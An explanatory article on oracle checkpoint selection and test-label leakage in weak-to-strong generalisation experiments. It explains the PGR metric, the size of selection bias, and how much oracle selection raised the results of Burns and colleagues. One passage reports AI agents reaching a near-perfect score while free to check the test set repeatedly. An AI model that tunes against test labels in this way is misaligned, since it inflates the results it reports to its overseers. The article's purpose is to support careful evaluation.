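# Oracle checkpoint selection and evaluation leakage in weak-to-strong generalisation

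## What is weak-to-strong training, and how is its success measured?

In weak-to-strong training, a capable model learns a task from answers supplied by a less capable one. Researchers use it to study how people might supervise AI systems that outperform them. To measure success, experimenters score the trained model against a set of correct answers. The score shows how well the model learned from the weaker model's answers only if the experimenters use the correct answers for nothing else. One practice that breaks this condition is *oracle checkpoint selection*, in which experimenters save many versions of the model during training and report the one that scores best against the correct answers.

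### The problem the experiments imitate

AI companies train their assistants partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare or rate a model's responses, and further training makes the kind of response they preferred more likely. The method works when the raters can tell a good response from a bad one. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) ask what happens when raters cannot tell the difference. Their example is a model that writes a million lines of complicated code, where a human reviewer could not reliably say whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run. OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), describes humans as "weak supervisors" relative to such systems.

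This situation is hard to study directly, because checking whether the model had learned the task properly would require judgements that people cannot make. Burns and colleagues therefore used a small model in place of the human and a larger model in place of the superhuman system, on tasks whose answers people already know. Jan Leike, one of Burns's co-authors, describes the aim in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* as drawing out the strong model's capabilities as if one could train it on correct answers.

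Training pushes the larger model to reproduce the smaller model's answers, including the wrong ones, so one would expect it to behave like the smaller model. Burns and colleagues had reason to hope for more, because a large model already trained on a great deal of text may have most of what it needs for the task. The poor labels would then only have to indicate which task is wanted. After three years of follow-up work, *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) still calls it counterintuitive that the larger model does more than imitate the smaller one.

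### Three training runs

Every run starts from a pretrained language model, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained on the task. Fine-tuning then continues the training on labelled examples, where a label is the answer attached to an example. Labels that the experimenters take as correct are called the *ground truth*. Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which was pretrained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest.

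The first run produces the *weak supervisor*. For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues split each dataset in half, keeping related examples (such as two questions about the same passage) in the same half. They fine-tuned a small model on the first half with ground truth, then used its answers on the second half as the *weak labels*. The supervisor needs to label examples it has not trained on. A model tends to get its own training examples right because it has already seen the answers, so its labels for them would make it look more accurate than it is.

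In the second run, a larger model, the *strong student*, trains on the second half with the weak labels. On the language tasks these labels are probabilities, so a label might be "80% likely to be true" rather than simply "true". The third run fine-tunes the same large model on ground truth and gives the *strong ceiling*, an estimate of what the model can do on the task with correct labels. All three models then answer the same test questions, which none of them trained on.

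The other tasks follow the same plan. For chess, the supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles labelled with the correct moves, the student trained on another 50,000 labelled with the supervisor's moves, and the test used 5,000. For reward modelling, described below, the supervisor trained on half of the available human comparisons and then labelled the other half for the student.

Burns and colleagues do not specify which half the ceiling trains on, and OpenAI's code repository, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), contains two arrangements. The original script trains the ceiling on the second half, so the student and the ceiling see identical examples and only the labels differ. The script that replaced it trains each size of model once, on the first half with ground truth, and uses the resulting model both as a supervisor for larger models and as the ceiling for its own size. This saves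 computation, but the student and its ceiling differ in their examples as well as their labels. If the halves are random, the effect is probably small. OpenAI warns that the code does not use exactly the paper's settings, so neither script is firm evidence of which half the ceiling trained on in the published experiments.

### Performance gap recovered

The usual measure of success is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

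PGR = (student score − weak score) / (ceiling score − weak score)

Suppose the weak supervisor answers 60% of the test questions correctly, the strong student 70% and the strong ceiling 80%. The student has covered 10 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 10/20, or 0.5, often written as 50%. PGR is 1 if the student matches the ceiling and negative if it does worse than its supervisor.

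A student that imitates its supervisor perfectly scores 0. If it gives the supervisor's answer to every test question, its accuracy is also 60%, so the numerator is 0. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with openly available models, points out that this is a different failure from memorising individual training examples. A model that has only memorised examples does badly on new questions. A perfect imitator answers new questions as it was trained to, reproducing the supervisor's mistakes even on questions neither model has seen. The student's official objective is to match the weak labels, but a student that fully achieves it is no more accurate than its supervisor.

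Because PGR is a ratio, the change in accuracy behind a given rise in PGR depends on the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. In the example above, a rise in PGR from 50% to 55% corresponds to one more correct answer in a hundred. If the gap were only four points, the same rise would correspond to one more in five hundred, a difference that could easily arise by chance on a test of ordinary size. PGR is not meaningful when there is no gap to recover. EleutherAI set aside four of its 25 datasets because supervisor, student and ceiling all scored nearly perfectly, and OpenAI's plotting code leaves out any pair in which the supervisor does better than the ceiling.

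PGR remains the field's common metric. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), a mathematical analysis of much simpler models, uses it unchanged and likewise trains teacher and student on separate data.

### Steps, checkpoints and early stopping

The student's score depends on when in training it is tested. A neural network is a very large collection of adjustable numbers. At each *training step*, the computer compares the model's answers on a small batch of examples with the labels, then adjusts the numbers so that the answers would fit those labels slightly better. One pass through all the examples is an *epoch*. Burns and colleagues trained their chess models on 50,000 puzzles for five epochs in batches of 32, or roughly 7,800 steps. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the model saved at a particular step. Checkpoints from step 500 and step 5,000 can give different answers to the same questions,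 so someone has to decide which one counts as the result.

The simplest rule is to fix the length of training in advance and keep the last copy. The textbook alternative is *early stopping*. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016) note in *Deep Learning* that as a large model trains, its error on the training examples keeps falling, while its error on examples held back from training falls at first and then begins to rise. Early stopping therefore saves a copy each time the error on the held-back examples reaches a new low and, when training ends, returns the copy with the lowest such error.

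The examples held back for such decisions form the *validation set*. A further portion, the *test set*, gives the final score. The two need to be separate because a choice based on one set of questions is fitted to those questions. *Datasets*, a lesson in Google's introductory machine learning course, likens repeated tuning against a test set to a teacher "teaching to the test". It adds that even well-separated validation and test sets "wear out" with use.

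In ordinary machine learning, the training, validation and test labels all come from the same source. In a weak-to-strong experiment they can come from different sources, so it matters whose labels the validation set contains. EleutherAI used a model with half a billion parameters to supervise one with eight billion, and divided its data as follows.

| Portion of the data | Labels | Use |
|---|---|---|
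| Weak training set | Ground truth | Trains the supervisor |
| Strong training set | Weak labels | Trains the student |
| Validation set | Weak labels | Decides which student checkpoint to keep |
| Test set | Ground truth | Scores all the models |

If the third row contains weak labels, early stopping keeps the checkpoint that best agrees with the supervisor on new examples, a rule that a real supervisor could follow. Replacing those labels with ground truth turns the procedure into oracle checkpoint selection. This might change only one line of code, and it would not change the training itself.

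Burns and colleagues chose checkpoints by permissible rules for their main results. On the language tasks, they trained for up to two epochs and used the weak labels to decide when to stop early. On chess and reward modelling, they did no early stopping and kept the final checkpoint. They also tested oracle selection as a separate diagnostic. It raised PGR further, and they described it as cheating.

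### What plain fine-tuning achieved in 2023

Burns and colleagues tested three families of tasks. The first was 22 public language datasets, on topics including ethics, commonsense reasoning and the sentiment of short texts. They converted each dataset into yes-or-no questions with the two answers equally common, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The second was chess puzzles, where the model sees the moves leading up to a position and has to produce the best next move. The third was reward modelling for ChatGPT, where the model reads a conversation with two possible replies and predicts which one a human labeller preferred. The ground truth here is a human judgement, so it is less reliable than the solution to a chess puzzle.

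Students fine-tuned on the weak labels, with no further technique, beat their supervisors in nearly every combination of sizes, but the margin depended heavily on the task. On the language datasets, PGR was above 20% even with very weak supervisors and often above 50% for the largest students. In chess, it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could pass 40% when supervisor and student were similar in size. For a given chess supervisor, a bigger student recovered a smaller share of the gap, the reverse of the trend on language tasks. Results were weakest in reward modelling, where PGR was typically about 10% and almost never above 20%. Reward modelling was also the task closest to how companies train assistants, and Burns and colleagues concluded that plain training on human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

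EleutherAI reproduced the basic effect, finding a positive PGR on all 21 of the datasets where there was a gap to recover. However, *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a persistent shortfall against models trained on ground truth. Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent improvement in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Two of them spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a task of predicting which chat reply people prefer, and reached a PGR of 0.23. A team of AI agents then reached 0.97 in five days, though the agents could check their score against the test set as often as they liked. The models in these experiments were small, with 0.5 and 4 billion parameters. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best methods in Anthropic's production training, the improvement was half a point, which was within the noise.

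### Who may use the ground truth

The rules for using ground truth are not the same for all three models in a weak-to-strong experiment. The supervisor may use it freely, because the supervisor represents a human with a given level of skill, and how the experimenter produced that skill doesn't affect the analogy. The experimenter can therefore choose the supervisor's checkpoint using a validation set with correct labels.

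The ceiling can use ground truth, and should use it well, because it is meant to show the most that the strong model can do. A badly tuned ceiling makes the student look better than it is. If poor tuning had left the ceiling in the earlier example at 76% instead of 80%, the same student, still at 70%, would have a PGR of 10/16, about 0.63. Early stopping against correct validation labels is therefore good practice for the ceiling, provided the test set is not used for it.

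The student represents a model whose work nobody can check. In the conference version of their paper, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) allow ground truth for evaluation but note that it would not exist in the situation they have in mind. The experimenter may use it to measure the final student's accuracy, but not to choose when to stop training. If the student's accuracy reached 72% halfway through training and then settled at 70%, reporting the earlier checkpoint would raise PGR from 0.5 to 0.6. A supervisor with only weak labels could not have known to stop there.

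## Why does choosing a checkpoint by ground truth raise the score?

The checkpoint that scores best against ground truth may be a better model than the one a real supervisor would have kept. It may also have done well on the test questions by chance. Both raise the reported score, but a larger test set reduces only the effect of chance. The experimenter can still find a better model by using labels that the supervisor lacks.

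### Four selection rules

The earlier student peaked at 72% and ended at 70%, with its supervisor at 60% and its ceiling at 80%. In this example, these figures are true accuracies, meaning accuracy over an unlimited supply of test questions, and the student passes through 71% on the way down. An experimenter could report this single run in four ways. The scores below are invented for illustration.

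| Selection rule | Labels used to choose | Open to a real supervisor? | Expected score | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final checkpoint | None | Yes | 70% | 0.50 |
| Weak-label early stopping | Weak labels on held-out examples | Yes | 71% | 0.55 |
| Best on a separate validation set | Ground truth, on questions kept apart from the test | No | 72% | 0.60 |
| Best on the test set | Ground truth, on the test questions themselves | No | 73% | 0.65 |

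The last two rules are both forms of oracle selection. The test-set rule yields 73% here even though no checkpoint has a true accuracy above 72%.

The *oracle gap* is the difference between an oracle-selected score and one obtained without ground truth. Its size depends on which selection rules the experimenter compares. In this example, it could range from one point (72 against 71) to three (73 against 70). A reported oracle gap therefore means little unless the paper names both rules.

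### Real improvement and selection bias

A checkpoint's test score is its true accuracy plus some luck, which is positive if the test happens to contain many questions that the checkpoint gets right. If the experimenter chose the checkpoint without looking at the test answers, the luck averages out to zero over many possible test sets. The expected oracle gap then splits into two parts:

oracle gap = (true accuracy of the oracle's checkpoint − true accuracy of the other checkpoint) + average luck of the oracle's checkpoint

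The difference in true accuracy is the *real improvement*, and the average luck is the *selection bias*. In the example, test-set selection beats the final checkpoint by 3 points, of which 2 are real improvement and 1 is selection bias.

Selection bias cannot be negative on average. The highest score among the checkpoints is at least as high as the score of the truly best checkpoint, whose average score is its true accuracy. On average, the highest score is therefore at least as high as the true accuracy of any checkpoint in the run.

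The real improvement comes from a saved model that answers new questions better, but the supervisor has difficulty recognising it. Suppose the supervisor answers 600 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly. Whenever the student and supervisor disagree, exactly one of them is right. The halfway checkpoint disagrees with the supervisor on 200 questions and is right on 160 of those, so it answers 600 − 40 + 160 = 720 correctly. A later checkpoint disagrees on only 130 questions and is right on 120, which gives 600 − 10 + 120 = 710. The later checkpoint is less accurate but matches 87% of the weak labels, compared with 80% for the halfway checkpoint. Weak-label early stopping selects the later checkpoint because every disagreement counts against the student, including those where the student is right.

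A separate ground-truth validation set removes the selection bias. The winning checkpoint probably had some luck on the validation questions, but that luck does not carry over to the test questions, so its test score is an unbiased estimate of its true accuracy. The real improvement from choosing by ground truth remains, so an experimenter who keeps validation and test data strictly apart, as textbooks recommend, can still report a student that no real supervisor could have picked out.

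Validation scores are noisy even when they are computed with ground-truth labels, so using them to choose a checkpoint does not guarantee a better one. With a small validation set, the experimenter may pick a checkpoint that is worse than the final one, which makes the "real improvement" negative.

### How much luck alone can add

Suppose an experimenter saves 20 checkpoints, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and scores them all on the same 1,000 questions. The checkpoints are equally accurate, so any gain from picking the one with the highest score is selection bias caused by luck.

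The standard error of one score, its typical distance from the true accuracy, is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or about 1.45 percentage points. If the checkpoints made their errors independently, their scores would behave like 20 draws from a bell curve with that standard deviation. The largest of 20 such draws is on average 1.87 standard errors above the centre. The highest score would therefore be too high by 1.87 × 1.45 ≈ 2.7 points on average, giving 72.7% for a model that is right 70% of the time. With 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, that adds 2.7/20, or about 14 percentage points, to the PGR.

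It is unrealistic to treat checkpoints from one training run as independent. On yes-or-no questions, two independent models with 70% accuracy would disagree on 42% of them (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Neighbouring checkpoints differ by a few hundred training steps and usually disagree far less often. An easy batch of questions then raises all their scores together, which gives no checkpoint an advantage.

If each pair of checkpoints instead disagrees on 5% of the questions, the difference between two scores depends on only about 50 questions, and its standard deviation is √(0.05 / 1,000), or 0.71 points. Each checkpoint's own share of that variation is 0.71/√2 = 0.5 points. The expected excess falls to 1.87 × 0.5 ≈ 0.9 points, or about 5 points of PGR.

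For checkpoints of equal quality, the calculation generalises to

selection bias ≈ m × √(d / 2n)

where n is the number of test questions, d is the share on which two checkpoints disagree, and m depends on the number of checkpoints. The value of m is 1.16 for 5 checkpoints, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. Saving five times as many checkpoints therefore raises the bias by only about a third, provided they disagree as often as before. Quadrupling the number of test questions halves it.

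*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that contemporary image classifiers are highly similar, and that this similarity makes a shared test set harder to overfit, both in theory and in experiments. Two models that are 85% similar can still differ in accuracy by as much as 15 points.

The 0.9-point figure is a rough guide, because real checkpoints vary in quality and in how similar they are to each other. If one checkpoint is far better than the rest, it is selected regardless of luck, so the bias is smaller. The bias is larger if the model's answers change a lot during training. Averaging over many runs or datasets does not remove the bias, because the experimenter takes the maximum in every run and so overestimates the score each time.

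In PGR, the same excess counts for more when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is narrow:

| Supervisor-to-ceiling gap | PGR added by 0.9 points of accuracy | PGR added by 2.7 points of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 5 points | 14 points |
| 10 points | 9 points | 27 points |
| 5 points | 19 points | 54 points |

A narrow gap magnifies real improvement in the same way. Oracle selection added roughly 5 to 15 points of PGR in the original weak-to-strong experiments, and luck on a modest test set could account for a noticeable part of a gain that size.

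### Measuring the two parts separately

The most direct measurement of the split comes from graph anomaly detection, the task of picking out unusual graphs. A graph is a network of points and links, such as the atoms and bonds in a molecule. Developers usually train the detectors only on normal graphs because labelled anomalies are scarce. Like a weak supervisor, the eventual user has no correct answers to use when choosing a checkpoint.

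Lu and Yan (2026), in *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?*, examined the code of UB-GOLD, a widely used benchmark in this field. Its shared training loop kept whichever checkpoint scored best on the test set, a rule the benchmark's paper does not describe. Eight of 14 other released code bases also used test labels to choose checkpoints or training settings.

Lu and Yan trained the benchmark's 12 detectors on nine datasets and applied several selection rules to the same runs. They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random anomaly above a random normal graph, on a scale of 0 to 100 where guessing gives 50. Test-set selection scored 5.12 points higher than the final checkpoint, with a 95% interval from 3.97 to 6.24. It scored 4.13 points higher than a label-free rule that keeps the checkpoint with the lowest average anomaly score on held-out normal graphs. Other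 label-free rules that covered all 12 detectors did no better on average, so the gap is not due to comparing against one poorly chosen rule.

Splitting the test graphs in half at random separates real improvement from luck. For each of 480 runs on eight of the datasets, a checkpoint was chosen on one half and scored on the other, over 200 random splits. Checkpoints chosen this way beat the final checkpoint by 2.86 points, which is real improvement. Scoring on the same half used to choose the checkpoint added another 3.64 points, which is selection bias. The total gap of 6.50 points is larger than the 5.48 points on the full test sets of the same runs, as the noise calculation predicts, because halving a test set makes its scores noisier. Some of the halves were very small, with only 40 graphs in one dataset.

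The split between real improvement and selection bias varied widely across detectors. InfoGraph-IF had 8.44 points of real improvement and 3.04 of selection bias. SIGNET had 6.33 points of selection bias, and its real improvement was −1.45, with an interval that included zero. Oracle selection therefore made SIGNET look much better without finding a reliably better checkpoint.

Two further checks by Lu and Yan support the conclusion that both parts are substantial. First, they shuffled the test labels so that one checkpoint could beat another only by chance. The best checkpoint still scored 3.80 points higher than the last one, compared with 5.32 points under the true labels. The 3.80 figure overstates the contribution of luck, partly because they took the maximum over the whole run without applying the benchmark's early-stopping condition. Second, they found the best stopping point in one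 run and used it in another run with a different random seed (the number that fixes the random choices made during training). About half of the advantage, 2.55 of 5.32 points, carried over. For several detectors, then, ground truth provided general information about when to stop that a user without labels would not have had.

### Inflation in other settings

Comparing the two oracle rules isolates the selection bias. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) made this comparison in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* for hyperparameters, the settings an experimenter fixes before training, such as how long to train and how far each step adjusts the model. They trained 36,000 models on two image-style benchmarks and three language tasks. In each run they trained models with 30 random combinations of settings, chose one winner by validation accuracy and another by test accuracy, and scored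 both on the test set. Both rules use ground truth, so if the validation and test sets are equally large, the rules find equally good models on average and the difference in scores is entirely selection bias.

The difference was 0.08 to 0.18 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and 1.26 to 2.81 points on RTE, a small dataset of questions about whether one sentence follows from another. When Fregonara and colleagues tested the selected CIFAR-10 models on 2,000 new images, the two kinds of selected model performed alike, as one would expect if the original advantage was luck.

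They describe the inflation as mild because it was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs in 35 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark. This is reassuring for a single run but less so for an average over many runs, because averaging reduces random variation but not bias.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022) had earlier made a similar comparison for checkpoints in *Revisiting Parameter-Efficient Tuning*. They split the RTE development set in half, chose the checkpoint on either the first or the second half, and reported accuracy on the second half in both cases. Across 20 runs of ordinary fine-tuning, choosing on the second half rather than the first added between 0 and 0.3 points, depending on whether they stopped by loss or by accuracy. For prefix tuning, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of extra inputs, it added about 9 points.

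*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) provides the broadest measurement, comparing correct and faulty procedures on 2,047 tabular datasets. Using test data to decide when to stop training raised AUROC by an average of 0.8 points on a 0-to-100 scale, and the effect was positive on 76% of the datasets. Picking the best of ten model configurations on the test set raised it by 4.0 points compared with picking one at random.

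Hossain, Fuad and colleagues (*The Selection Rule Decides the Winner*, 2026) studied detecting unusual points in a single large graph, such as fraudulent accounts in a payment network. They trained three detectors for 400 epochs with ten random seeds, and scored each run at both its best test epoch and its best validation epoch. For their own detector, choosing the epoch by test score instead of validation score raised the result by 0.2 to 8.0 points, depending on the graph.

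| Work | What it compares | Added by the test-set choice |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and Yan | Best test checkpoint against final checkpoint | 5.12 points of AUROC |
| Lu and Yan | Best test checkpoint against a label-free choice | 4.13 points of AUROC |
| Hossain and colleagues | Best test epoch against best validation epoch | 0.2 to 8.0 points of AUROC |
| Roth | Stopping on test data against a correct procedure | 0.8 points of AUROC |
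| Fregonara and colleagues | Best settings on test data against best on validation data | 0.1 to 2.8 points of accuracy |
| Chen and colleagues | Best checkpoint on the reporting half against best on the other half | 0 to 9 points of accuracy |

### Why the sizes differ

The figures vary partly because the studies compare different things. Fregonara and colleagues compare two rules that both use ground truth, so their figures contain no real improvement. Lu and Yan compare an oracle with rules that use no anomaly labels, so their figures include real improvement as well. Lu and Yan's comparison is closer to the weak-to-strong case, where the alternative to oracle selection is a rule that doesn't use ground truth.

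How much the score rises depends on the amount of test data too. Fregonara and colleagues drew their CIFAR-10 splits from 60,000 images and their RTE splits from 2,767 examples. The CIFAR-10 models were also more than 92% accurate, and scores near 100% vary less by chance than scores near 70%.

Roth tested the effect of sample size by drawing samples of different sizes from the larger datasets. With 2,000 rows, the best of ten configurations gained 5.3 points, and Roth attributes 88% of that gain to noise. With 10,000 rows, the gain was 3.9 points, and only 10% of it was noise. The rest came from real differences in quality between the configurations, which more data does not remove. These percentages are uncertain. Roth estimates the noise from the gain from trying ten random seeds, which fell from 5.9 points at 2,000 rows to 0.7 at 5,000. If noise shrank with the square root of the sample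 size, that gain would have fallen only to about 3.7. The larger samples also came from a smaller group of datasets, which may explain some of the drop.

How much the model changes between checkpoints matters just as much. When Roth trained logistic regression, picking the best of 100 random seeds gained nothing, because the solution does not depend on the seed and the candidates were identical. The same practice gained 2.6 points for random forests, which build many decision trees with random variations. Prefix tuning is an extreme case in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. Its accuracy was only about 58% when they chose checkpoints on separate data, and its results varied widely between runs, so there were many chances for a checkpoint to score well by luck.

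Hossain and colleagues similarly relate the size of the gain to how much the test score still changes from epoch to epoch late in training. If training has settled, the best epoch is hardly better than its neighbours. In their experiments, the test-set rule added 4.5 to 8.0 points on three graphs where earlier researchers had created "anomalies" by relabelling small ordinary categories, but only 0.2 to 1.4 points on three graphs with real fraud labels.

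Their larger gains probably include real improvement too. The validation set contained only the kind of anomaly the detector had trained on, while the test set on the relabelled graphs also contained kinds it had never seen. When they scored only the unseen kinds, the gain on one graph grew from 7.9 to 17.8 points. Performance on familiar anomalies was evidently a poor way to choose the best epoch for unfamiliar ones. Weak-label early stopping has a similar weakness, because agreement with the supervisor is a poor measure of accuracy on questions the supervisor gets wrong.

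### Whether rankings survive

An inflated score does less harm if readers only want to know which method is best and every method gains the same amount. When Fregonara and colleagues tuned every model on the test set, the order stayed the same on three benchmarks, and on each of the other two only one pair of almost equal models swapped places. When they tuned only one model on the test set and its rivals on validation data, 18 of the 40 models overtook a rival. Comparing an oracle-selected score with an honestly selected one is therefore much riskier than comparing two scores of the same kind.

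The gains vary more between methods when the methods differ in stability. Lu and Yan found that the same two methods led under every checkpoint rule, but the order below them changed. The rank correlation between test-set selection and the label-free rule was 0.76, where 1 means identical order. The correlation between two rules that both avoided anomaly labels was slightly lower, at 0.70, so not all of the reordering is due to the oracle. When Hossain and colleagues stopped choosing epochs on the test set, the leading detector changed on two of the seven graphs where all three detectors could run. On one of them, a detector fell from first place to last, although its lead had not been statistically significant.

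The same problem affects judgements about which parts of a method are useful. When Hossain and colleagues removed one component of their detector and the filter attached to it, the best test score on one graph fell by 3.8 points. At the epoch chosen on validation data, the score fell by only 1.5 points, which could have been chance. They conclude that a component can look useful partly because it makes training less stable, which produces higher peaks in the test score, and choosing the epoch by test score selects those peaks.

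If luck adds the same amount to the scores of the supervisor, the student and the ceiling, PGR does not change, because both differences in its formula stay the same. Real improvement from choosing a better checkpoint is unlikely to cancel in this way, because the student trains on the supervisor's mistakes and the ceiling does not. Oracle selection helps most when a student's performance climbs high and then declines. It helps less when the training method prevents the decline, so it can hide that method's advantage, which would matter to a supervisor who has to keep the final checkpoint.

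## How much did oracle selection add in weak-to-strong experiments?

Burns and colleagues measured the oracle gap on two of their three families of tasks. On reward modelling, reporting the best checkpoint instead of the final one raised PGR by about 5 percentage points. On the language datasets, it raised PGR by 15 points compared with the final checkpoint and by 10 points compared with weak-label early stopping. Their main results exclude these gains, and the only reported number that includes them is a PGR of 30–40% on reward modelling. Later readers could easily mistake that number for something a real supervisor might achieve.

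### Reward modelling

A student trained on unlimited weak labels should in theory end up copying its supervisor exactly, with a PGR of 0. Real training runs are far too short for that, but a student might still move partway towards it. Burns and colleagues checked for this by testing students against ground truth throughout training.

Reward modelling is a useful case because training lasts a single epoch, so the student sees each comparison once and has little chance to memorise it. If its accuracy on new comparisons falls, the cause is probably something else, such as learning the supervisor's systematic errors.

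When the supervisor and student were close in size, the student's accuracy typically rose throughout the run. When the student was much larger, its accuracy often rose at first but began to fall well before the end of the epoch, so the best checkpoint could be substantially more accurate than the final one.

The gain of about 5 points covers all the pairs, including those with no decline. Plain fine-tuning usually recovered only about 10% of the gap on this task, so 5 more points increases the recovery by roughly half.

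The 5-point gain from oracle selection is relative to the final checkpoint only. Burns and colleagues give no result for early stopping on weak labels in reward modelling, so it is unclear how much of that gain a permissible rule could have achieved.

### Language datasets

Accuracy on the language datasets followed a similar pattern. For these datasets, Burns and colleagues compared three checkpoints from each run: the one with the highest ground-truth accuracy, the one that agreed most with the weak labels on held-out examples, and the last.

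| Task and pairs | Oracle compared with | Gain in PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Reward modelling, all pairs | Final checkpoint | About 5 points |
| Language, all pairs | Final checkpoint | 15 points |
| Language, all pairs | Weak-label early stopping | 10 points |
| Language, large gaps only | Weak-label early stopping | 15 points |

Across all pairs, the oracle's advantage over the final checkpoint was 15 points. For pairs in which the student was much larger than the supervisor, the oracle's advantage over weak-label early stopping was also 15 points, but adding a confidence loss (a training term that reinforces the student's confidence in its own answers) cut that to roughly 5.

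Across all pairs, early stopping on weak labels added about 5 points, which narrowed the gap to the oracle from 15 points to 10. A real supervisor could therefore have obtained about a third of the benefit of perfect stopping, but the rest depended on labels that the supervisor does not have.

Burns and colleagues report no oracle gap for chess, but another of their comparisons suggests there was one. The models had seen chess games in pretraining and could attempt the puzzles without fine-tuning. In some cases, a student trained by a much weaker supervisor solved fewer puzzles than the same model had before fine-tuning. Oracle selection that included the starting model (step 0) would have beaten the final checkpoint in those cases. The comparison does not show whether the students' accuracy rose before it fell.

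### Medians and luck

The figures for all pairs come from plots by Burns and colleagues, which show the median PGR of the best checkpoints and the median PGR of the final checkpoints. Each median is taken over all supervisor-student pairs and, for language, over all datasets. A rise in the median can differ a good deal from the rise in a typical pair. Suppose three students finish with PGRs of 10%, 20% and 60%, and their best checkpoints reach 40%, 25% and 60%. The median rises by 20 points, from 20% to 40%, but the individual gains are 30, 5 and 0 points, with a median of 5.

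Readers cannot correct an individual published result by subtracting 10 or 15 points, because a student close in size to its supervisor may have gained almost nothing from oracle selection, and a much larger student may have gained more than the median.

Luck also contributed, because Burns and colleagues chose the best checkpoint using the same test labels they used to measure its accuracy. They acknowledge in a footnote that their best accuracies "may slightly overstate accuracy, due to noisy evaluations", but do not estimate by how much. They also did not repeat the selection on a separate set of labelled questions, which would have removed the bias.

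Indirect evidence suggests that luck was not the main cause. Luck adds more to PGR when the supervisor and ceiling are close together, so it should produce the largest gains among pairs of similar size. In the language results, however, the advantage over weak-label stopping was 15 points for large gaps and 10 points overall. This is not conclusive, since luck can also add more when a student changes more during training. But given this pattern and the falling accuracy curves, a real difference between the checkpoints is the more likely explanation.

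### Which results used the oracle

Burns and colleagues call early stopping with ground-truth labels cheating and say it is not a valid method. The table compares the selection rules for their main results with those for two smaller experiments.

| Experiment | Length of training | Reported checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Language, fine-tuning | Up to 2 epochs | Best accuracy against held-out weak labels |
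| Language, linear probes | Up to 200 epochs | Best agreement with held-out weak labels |
| Chess | 5 epochs | Final |
| Reward modelling | 1 epoch | Final |
| Image classification | 20 or 5 epochs, depending on the student | No rule given |

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations while the model stays fixed. In the image experiment, AlexNet, an old network, supervised probes on two newer ones. One probe trained for 20 epochs and the other for 5, and the paper gives no reason for the difference. Choosing the number of epochs means choosing when to stop training, so it would be useful to know how these numbers were chosen.

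In the paper's best-known result, GPT-4 recovered about half of the gap on language tasks with supervision from a GPT-2-level model. Burns and colleagues chose the checkpoint by early stopping on weak labels rather than using an oracle, but they consulted ground truth while developing their methods.

Burns and colleagues reason that if students lose accuracy by imitating their supervisors' errors, a better stopping rule or some form of regularisation (any technique that discourages a model from fitting its labels too closely) might recover part of the loss. They tried stronger weight decay, which pulls the model's parameters towards zero; dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training; limits on how far each layer could change; and averaging the parameters over the course of training. None gave a significant improvement, although Burns and colleagues did not tune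 every method fully. The 10 points on language tasks are therefore an estimate of what better stopping could achieve, and these techniques did not achieve that gain.

OpenAI's public announcement is less careful. In it, Burns and colleagues list "optimal early stopping" among the approaches that show "signs of life", alongside bootstrapping, in which each model in a chain supervises the next, larger one. They don't mention that optimal early stopping needs ground truth for every student, whereas bootstrapping needs only the labels used to train the first supervisor.

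### The 30–40% figure for reward modelling

Plain fine-tuning did poorly on reward modelling, so Burns and colleagues added a stage before the student saw any weak labels. In this stage, called *generative fine-tuning*, the student learns to predict the text of the conversations and replies in the reward-modelling data. It trains on both good and bad replies, without being told which reply people preferred. The idea is that a student more familiar with this material will need less help from the labels to work out the task.

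The extra stage also improves a model trained on ground truth, so Burns and colleagues applied it to the ceiling model too. Even with the higher ceiling, PGR rose by "approximately 10-20%". These must be percentage points, because raising a PGR of 10% by a fifth of its value would give only 12%, and oracle selection could hardly have lifted that to 30% or more.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" reports that combining generative fine-tuning with ground-truth early stopping brought PGR on reward modelling to approximately 30–40%, which would make it competitive with the language and chess results. The comparison is uneven because those results did not use ground-truth early stopping. With it, the median PGR on language tasks would have been about 10 points higher.

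What would remain without the oracle? Burns and colleagues give no single number in the text, but their other figures allow two rough estimates:

- Starting from the usual 10% and adding 10 to 20 points for generative fine-tuning gives 20–30%.
- Starting from 30–40% and removing the usual 5 points for the oracle gives 25–35%.

Both assume that the gains add up, which may not be true. Still, a PGR between 20% and 35% is a reasonable reading of the evidence. Generative fine-tuning seems to have produced most of the gain, and it needs no preference labels. However, some of the replies came from people or stronger models, so their text may have contained information that a real supervisor could not provide.

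The paper appears to maintain this distinction in its opening chart. The caption names generative fine-tuning as the best method for reward modelling and does not mention early stopping. In a further check, the improvement from generative fine-tuning remained when the supervisor also received the extra stage.

### How later papers chose their checkpoints

Papers that build on this work often give the length of training but not which checkpoint they report. Researchers who always keep the last checkpoint may feel that there is nothing to explain, so the omission is not evidence of oracle selection, but readers cannot rule it out.

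EleutherAI gives the clearest account of its checkpoint selection. It trained for three epochs and kept the student checkpoint with the best AUROC on a validation set of weak labels. AUROC measures how well the student ranks the examples, so the choice depends on more than how often the student's answers match the weak labels.

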